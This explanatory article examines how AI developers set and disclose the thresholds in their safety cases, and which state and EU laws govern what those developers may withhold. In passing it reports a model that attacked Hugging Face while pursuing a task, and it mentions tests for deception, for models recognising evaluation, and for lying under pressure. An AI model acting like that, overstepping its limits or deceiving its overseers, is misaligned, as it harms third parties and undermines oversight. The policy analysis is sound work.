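# Undisclosed thresholds and risk formulas in AI safety cases, and how much weight they deserve

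## What a safety case is and where numbers enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the developers of the most capable AI models have started to do the same. An AI safety case usually includes a number, such as a test score, a pass mark or an estimated probability of disaster. Developers often publish the number without the calculation that produced it. A regulator, customer or board member who has to act on the case then needs a way to decide how much weight to give an unexplained number.

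### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

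An example with invented figures shows how the parts connect. A developer wants to release a chatbot to anyone with a free account, and claims that it will not enable an untrained person to make a biological weapon. The argument is that making such a weapon requires solving a series of laboratory problems, and that a model unable to solve them cannot guide a novice through them. The evidence is a test made up of such problems. The model solved 35% of them, and a panel of specialists had agreed beforehand that a model scoring under 60% would not be able to help a novice.

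The test result shows only that the model's score of 35% is below the 60% threshold. The claim that a model scoring 59% is harmless depends on the panel's reasoning. If the developer publishes the threshold without that reasoning, readers have the claim and the evidence but are missing most of the argument.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI safety case of the same form, which they call an inability argument, and give it a numerical objective. In their sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Observation alone could not show that a system meets this objective, because it would take roughly thirty million years of operation without such an event to support a rate that low with 95% confidence.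 A developer can therefore only reach a conclusion about 10⁻⁷ through a risk model, which estimates harm from assumptions about who would attempt an attack, how often and with what success.

A safety case also requires more of a developer than a safety framework does. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities and the thresholds at which extra safeguards become necessary. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer can follow its framework fully and still have no safety case, because it must also justify the framework itself, explaining why the thresholds are set where they are and why a system below them is safe enough to release. By that standard, a safety case must include how each threshold was derived.

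### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, since a company could satisfy the rules without fully assessing its own system. Safety cases put the burden on the company to argue that the outcome would be safe. The defence and aerospace industries adopted them, followed by the makers of driverless cars.

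Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Practitioners mostly think they are effective, while some critics argue that they give a false sense of assurance. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what the company had already decided.

The AI field began adopting safety cases in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda that year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Anthropic also published sketches of possible arguments and warned that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

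Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have tended to write theirs around the time of release, and to argue from the fact that tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. If they are right, an AI safety case depends more on test scores and pass marks than an aviation one does, because it has less other evidence, and so the missing calculations matter more.

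### Four jobs for a number

A number can do any of four jobs in a safety case.

- It can measure a capability. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main internal test set, against about 0.99 for the older GPT-3.5, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). (Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so lower is better.)
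- It can mark the line at which somebody has to act. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and has to prepare a new safety case once the model has gone beyond that allowance.
- It can combine several findings into a score. A developer might rate a misuse scenario 1 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity, and multiply the two to get 5.
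- It can state confidence in the whole case. Anthropic's sketches describe the ideal conclusion as a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

The combined score shows most clearly why a reader would want the formula, because the choice of formula can change which scenario ranks as worse. If the developer multiplies the two ratings, a scenario rated 2 and 3 is worse than the scenario rated 1 and 5, by 6 to 5. If the developer averages them, the scenario rated 1 and 5 is worse, by 3 to 2.5.

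Thresholds for action raise a different difficulty because they need not be stated as numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on a model called Astra after its own evaluations indicated that the model might meet the Critical level for cyber capability, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. But when a company describes a level in words, someone still has to decide which test results count as reaching it, and that decision sets a threshold that may not appear in the published policy.

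The same number can also be used both as a measurement and as a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity figures in November 2026 as measurements. In the same post, he proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some concrete milestone. Computing the figures correctly is enough to justify them as measurements, but setting a limit requires a reason to think that danger begins at that value and not at another.

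### What is undisclosed, and to whom

"Undisclosed" can mean at least three things. A reader may lack the value itself, its derivation (the assumptions and calculation that led to it), or the data behind it. In the chatbot example, the value is 60%, and the derivation is whatever reasoning led the specialists to it. The data would include the test problems, the model's answers and the panel's individual judgements.

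In practice, a developer can disclose some of these and withhold others. OpenAI has published perplexity values, and the formula is in any textbook, but the test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. With the specialists' 60% threshold, the developer could do the opposite by releasing every test problem without explaining why it chose 60%. Sometimes the value itself is undisclosed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has recommended that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "specific blocking thresholds" for this. A developer could follow that advice without telling anyone outside the company what its thresholds are.

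Who the reader is also matters, because a developer can withhold a figure from one audience and give it to another. Four audiences are worth distinguishing.

The public generally sees the least. A regulator may see more, depending on the law. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's frontier AI transparency act and under the European Union's AI Act.

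Some reviewers work under contract. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to a list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, its tests for behaviour such as deception. Terms quoted in the newsletter writer thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give Transluce access to safety case documentation, but thezvi says Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public.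 Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can assess. The public could therefore see Apollo's conclusion with only a note that the evidence Apollo saw has been removed.

Outsiders are most likely to forget that a safety case's audience includes the developer's own board. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A board committee can oversee a decision from a summary, so somebody has to establish separately whether it has seen how the staff derived a threshold.

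Developers withhold information for three main reasons. The first is to prevent misuse. A full account of how a developer derived a biological threshold might have to list the steps at which weapon makers usually fail and how to get past them. The second is commercial. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", although he judged it worthwhile. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers both reasons, since it lets OpenAI withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. The third is to prevent gaming of tests. Public test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory, and a developer that knows another body's exact pass mark can tune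 a model to meet it.

### OpenAI's safety cases in 2026

OpenAI took up the term "safety case" in earnest after July 2026, when one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its controls. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success). OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally rise to the level of a safety case.

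OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. An engineer certifying a new aircraft has a fair idea of how aircraft fail. OpenAI's point is that its next model may behave in ways that the last one gave it no reason to look for.

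The guidelines are mostly about procedure. A second member of the team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the team behind the training run has to respond, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the argument's claims. Numbers play a minor part. For instance, the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

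In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought that implementing the full list would put the company far ahead of current practice, but doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November OpenAI was writing as though it already had safety cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced the four outside reviews and, in a passage that thezvi quotes, described them as "complementing our safety cases". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed two days later, covers the rest of a model's life as well as training. It describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. This is closer to the whole-life approach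 that Feakins and colleagues want.

The change of wording took seven weeks, and it does not show that the documents now meet the standard OpenAI described as an aspiration in September. Transluce may learn more about that from a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan to conduct over about eight weeks in early 2027. This assessment is to include information on how evaluation results feed into decisions to release a model.

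## Recording what a safety document says about each number

A reader who has to judge a safety case can start by listing the numbers on which its conclusion rests and filling in the same short record for each one. The point of the exercise is to separate the results, which developers usually print, from the reasons for the limits, which they often leave out. The record has eight fields:

- The measure: the test, the scoring rule and the conditions, such as whether the model's safeguards were running.
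- The threshold: the value, and what the developer concludes on each side of it.
- The setter and the date: who chose the value, and whether they chose it before seeing the model's score.
- The stated reason: the developer's own explanation, copied out.
- The derivation: the data, assumptions and calculation, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
- The uncertainty: the margin of error on the score and on the threshold.
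- The outside readers: anyone beyond the company who has seen more than the public has.
- The decision: what the developer would have done differently if the score had fallen on the other side.

The stated reason and the derivation are easy to confuse. "Our threat analysis supports this limit" is a reason, but a reader couldn't use it to recalculate the limit. If a field is empty, it helps to note whether the developer openly withheld the information, put it in another document or never mentioned it.

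The record should also include each document's version, because developers revise their policies often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced those versions.

### Three thresholds from one document

Anthropic printed many of its thresholds beside its results in the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a card is the report a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic was mainly assessing whether each model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It requires these stricter protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

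Three of the card's biology tests give quite different records.

| Field | Virology Capabilities Test | Long-form virology tasks | Bioweapons knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of illustrated virology questions with every part right | Completion of multi-step tasks in acquiring a pathogen | Number of 33 questions on which the model matches or beats experts |
| Threshold | 22.1% | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in, more testing in between | 27 of 33 |
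| Setter and date | Anthropic, no date | Anthropic, no date | Anthropic, no date |
| Stated reason | Average score of human experts | None | Comparison with experts, but no reason for requiring over 80% of questions |
| Derivation | Public for the expert score | None | None for the 80% |
| Uncertainty | None in the text | None in the text | Low reliability, because people graded the answers |
| Outside readers | Anthropic's testing partners | Anthropic's testing partners | Anthropic's testing partners |
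| Decision | Need for ASL-3 safeguards | Need for ASL-3 safeguards | Need for ASL-3 safeguards |
| Scores | Both models above the threshold | Opus 4: 0.83 and 0.72; Sonnet 4: 0.55 and 0.635 | 17 of 33 for both models |

The 22.1% threshold is the easiest of these to trace. It is the average score of the expert volunteers who took the test, published by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created it. Anthropic counted the threshold as reached once a model equalled that score. An outsider can look up how SecureBio recruited the experts and ran the test. The expert average is still only a reference point, and Anthropic does not explain why danger might begin there and not at, say, the best expert's score.

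Anthropic gives no reason for either the 50% or the 80% cut-off, which it applies to both long-form tasks. It reports the first task as a "max of 5", the best result in five attempts, and the second as a "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A score of 0.72 could mean something different on each scale, so a reviewer should record the statistic along with the value.

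The 33 knowledge questions fall between the other two. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, wrote them, and an experiment in summer 2024 collected answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and people with doctorates in the field. The expert comparison is therefore based on data, but the requirement to match experts on more than 80% of questions has no stated reason. It is also demanding, because a model exactly as good as the experts would presumably beat them on about half of the questions and lose on the other half, apart from ties. By that reasoning, a score of 17 out of 33 looks like rough equality with experts, although Anthropic describes it as "well below the threshold of concern".

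The decision field is the most informative one here. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above the expert average on the first test and in the middle zone on the second, and Anthropic still released it without ASL-3 safeguards. Of the three tests, the model stayed clear of the threshold only on the one whose grading Anthropic considered unreliable. Anthropic must have based its decision mainly on other evidence, such as the judgement of outside biosecurity specialists who questioned the model for three days, and an uplift trial with a limit of 2.8.

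Anthropic did not break its own rules by doing this. Most of its tests were meant to rule a capability out, so a low score is evidence that the capability is absent, while a high score is inconclusive. Anthropic also described the virology test as saturated, since even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the expert average. But the threshold with the best public derivation therefore had almost no effect on the decision, and a reader who judged the card by that threshold would overestimate how well Anthropic had explained itself.

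Some of the card's tests had no fixed threshold. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a model was not dangerous. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41 and Opus 4 scored 0.45, with a margin of 0.08. Anthropic warned that this kind of comparison can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important line, because each model only has to score about the same as the one before it. In the record, the threshold for such a test is "the previous model's score", with a note that it changes from model to model.

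### Reached or not reached

Other developers report the outcome of a comparison without publishing the two numbers they compared. Google DeepMind's policy uses Critical Capability Levels, written descriptions of when a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind also defined an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the company next runs the tests.

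Google DeepMind's current policy is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. This version added another tier in some domains, called Tracked Capability Levels, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an update to its earlier announcement. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tier but found that the policy still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

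Google DeepMind's February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the model as having reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in August that the card lists two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning" as "not reached".

A reviewer who has only the word "reached" can record what was tested and the outcome, but not the score, the threshold or the distance from the alert to the critical level. Without these, the reviewer cannot tell whether the margin was narrow or wide. Before marking them as undisclosed, the reviewer should check whether another document gives them. Google DeepMind explains in *Frontier Safety*, a web page about the policy, that it puts full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards.

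Those reports can also help fill in the fields for reason and uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* bases its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because so little historical or empirical data exists. This is worth copying into the record, although knowing where the estimates came from isn't enough to reproduce them.

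xAI's documents show a threshold disappearing. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, promised quantitative thresholds, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced it in December, contained two. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

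Neither limit came with a reason. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 limit applied to users trying to trick the model into answering. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post notes that the written limit made no exception for coding models.

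The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and omits both numbers. xAI now refers to risk tiers, safety margins and acceptance criteria without giving a value for any of them, and describes the final decision as an overall judgement on all the evidence. Six weeks later, xAI reported in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the new model scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". FAIF is the June framework, which contains no such thresholds.

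The claim can still narrow the range of possible thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI lists among the tests it uses for these thresholds. If xAI has a separate limit for that test, the limit must be above 67.4%, which is about three times the expert average that Anthropic used in 2025. xAI's card does not specify a scoring rule, so its rule may have been easier than Anthropic's. xAI may also combine several tests into a single threshold. A reviewer can therefore sometimes enter a range for an undisclosed threshold, provided the entry also lists the assumptions behind it.

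A developer can change the measure as well as the limit. Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was 1.9% on a version of MASK that xAI had altered so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The correction may be sensible, but it means the 1.9% isn't directly comparable with the old limit of 50%.

OpenAI describes its High and Critical levels mostly in words, with a few numbers. One of the more exact thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues quote this threshold in a comparison of company policies published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, so OpenAI may have changed the wording since. Someone has to judge what counts as a generation, and that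 judgement belongs in the measure field. The field for the reason for choosing a fifth is blank.

### How twelve developers' policies compare

That threshold appears in the widest survey of current practice, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the published safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to write one.

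They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), giving quotations and reasons. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two other researchers checked all the scores for consistency.

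The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

In the second calculation, a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75% in governance but only 28% (30% in one passage of the study) in risk analysis, the category that covers thresholds and the reasons for them. A company that wants a better board structure can copy a peer's, but no developer has published a threshold derivation good enough for the others to copy.

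Stelling and colleagues traced the weakness to the first step. To justify a threshold, a company needs a risk tolerance, which is the most harm it will accept and with what probability. None of the twelve companies combined a level of harm with a probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or seriously injured people in the thousands, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give a probability it would tolerate. No company described a process for choosing a tolerance.

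A company needs a risk tolerance to calculate its thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Nine scored 10% or less for showing that their thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest on that criterion, at 50%, because it gave some reasons for matching its security levels to particular threats.

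The companies can answer that the field is young. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, and describe their criteria as an aspiration rather than what companies can currently achieve.

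Their scores also have limits. They assessed only the frameworks, so a threshold in a model card, such as Anthropic's 22.1%, did not count. They scored whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

At least one of the study's findings is disputable. It reports that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, yet xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like one. The researchers may have discounted it because xAI did not tie it to a specific capability level. Either way, a reviewer should check the company's document before repeating a general claim about the industry.

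### What STREAM asks about a threshold

A framework explains general policy, and the evidence about a particular model usually appears in its model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for these cards by researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, covers much of the record. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A card earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

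One criterion deals directly with thresholds. The developer earns half a point for stating whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, justify them briefly, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. If the developer interprets the scores differently from the test's designers, it must disclose that too.

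McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text to show what they want. In it, an imaginary developer registers a 60% threshold with an outside party before testing and takes a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. The developer explains that science undergraduates score 60%, and that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that cannot beat the undergraduates is unlikely to be dangerous. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to more tests. The developer also says its main doubt is that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most weapon makers would not use.

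That takes one paragraph and a two-row table, and it fills in most of the record. In the chatbot example, it would also have supplied the missing explanation of why specialists agreed on 60%.

Other criteria give credit for stating what evidence would prove the developer's overall conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about the results. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still earn the credit by giving it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about it.

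STREAM has a narrower purpose than the record. It grades reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use it to decide whether a model is safe, since a developer could describe a badly flawed test in full and score well. The grades are also coarse. Anthropic's entry for the virology test includes a threshold and a reason but not the date the company chose the threshold, so on a strict reading it would earn half a point. The entry for the long-form tasks has neither a reason nor a date, and would probably earn half a point as well. The record shows that difference. It also has a separate field for the derivation, whereas STREAM requires only a brief justification.

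### Counting faults

Reviewers should not rank developers by the number of problems in their records, because that total would mostly measure how much each company had published. Anthropic's card contains enough detail for a reader to notice the unexplained 80%, the two different statistics and a threshold that a model crossed without consequence. xAI's June framework contains no number that a reader could criticise in this way.

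Published rankings tend to reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. These rankings depend on what the raters choose to count. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

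A safer method is to count the fields a developer left blank separately from the problems in the fields it filled in, and to compare developers only on the same field. When xAI dropped its two limits, the criticisms of them no longer applied to its current policy, so its count of problems fell. But its count of blank fields rose, and outsiders could no longer check the next model against those limits.

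## What may be withheld, and who may see it

When the derivation field in the record is blank, the developer may have cut the derivation from a document it published, left it out of a summary, or never written it down. The laws on AI safety documents have different consequences in each case, so an assessor should work out which one applies before asking for the missing text.

### California's rule on cuts

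The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must each publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

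This covers a company's general approach to thresholds, but not the data or calculation behind a particular value. The chatbot developer with the 60% threshold could probably comply by writing that specialists choose its pass marks after studying likely attacks.

A developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years.

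Because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, a developer can leave out a great deal without redacting anything. If the chatbot developer had put the specialists' reasoning in its framework and then blacked it out, readers would find a note explaining the cut and would know that a full text existed. If it had instead described the test in two sentences and left the reasoning in an internal file, it would not have to include a note, and the five-year rule would not cover the file.

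California's government may not know much more than the public. Under SB 53, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. But the law does not require developers to send the office their unredacted frameworks, or the reasoning behind a threshold for public release.

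SB 53 also requires a covered company to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026. If SB 53 covers xAI and the change was material, that justification is the first place for an assessor to look for a reason.

The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it is more likely to deter an invented threshold than a poorly reasoned one. Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General without retaliation. Those reports are confidential too, so an employee's doubts about a threshold could reach the Attorney General without becoming public.

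### What OpenAI published to comply

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, shows how little a document written for these laws may reveal about a threshold. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but defines them entirely in words. At Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

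Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it and compares the results with preset performance levels that suggest it may have reached a new tier. OpenAI's framework doesn't include those levels or the company's estimates of the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

An assessor can still record from this that OpenAI set the levels, and did so before testing. Anthropic disclosed less than that about the three biology thresholds in its 2025 card. The values and their derivation remain blank in the record, and no redaction accounts for the gap.

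### New York's power to ask for more

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its text follows SB 53 closely and has the same redaction rules (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*).

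The act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, whereas California requires it only to describe its approach. A regulator could read "in detail" as including the reasons for a threshold's value, but the act does not explicitly require them.

The other difference, which may matter more, is that the act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office will receive confidential summaries of internal-use risk, like those in California, and can also make rules. It may consider new reporting or publication requirements, and one of the act's examples is requiring developers to send it their frameworks. New York could therefore ask for threshold derivations without passing another law, so an assessor working in 2027 should check the office's rules as well as the act.

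### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of these developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely repeats California's publication duties. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

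The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or copies.

The audit checks compliance. If a framework promises extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60%, the auditor can check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether 60% was the right threshold, so a company with a badly chosen threshold could pass every year.

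Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. If those authorities ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, although the act does not require a developer to provide one.

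The published report will still be useful to an assessor, because the auditor has to describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed. That description should help the assessor tell whether the auditor examined how a threshold was derived or only the framework that mentions it.

### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills on 9 September 2026, which CIO Dive described as establishing a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics and methods used in the assessment. An organisation with that expertise should be able to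 examine how a developer derived a threshold, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called the law the first framework of its kind in the nation. But no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Each organisation reports annually to the agency and the Legislature on its own standards and methods, not on the developers it has assessed. It may redact its report on the same grounds as a developer under SB 53.

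According to CalMatters, the second bill, AB 1405, would create a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people could not carry out the audits the bill covers. Members of the public could report misconduct by a registered auditor. An assessor could use the registry to look up the people who carried out an audit, but would not find a developer's calculations there.

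### The European Union's two sets of documents

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign it give their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where publication is needed, they can publish summaries. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework, which implies that the AI Office has a fuller document.

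Under the Code, companies must also explain more of their reasoning than the American laws require. A company has to define measurable risk tiers and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers each model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If any authority has a written explanation of a threshold that the public lacks, it is probably the AI Office.

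The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model if the documents aren't enough, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so an investigation could settle a question about a threshold without making the derivation public.

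### What a confidential reviewer can vouch for

Developers also share information by choice. Anthropic says it keeps some biological thresholds and results out of its public documents but gives them to its testing partners. Outside reviewers have read unredacted risk reports and commented on the redactions.

Some people within a company also see more than the public does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally gives results for the final models. For its internal decision, Anthropic compiled a separate report with the scores of every version it had tested during training. That report went to the chief executive, the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board may therefore have seen scores that are missing from the public card. A second internal team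 critiqued the testers' findings, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results.

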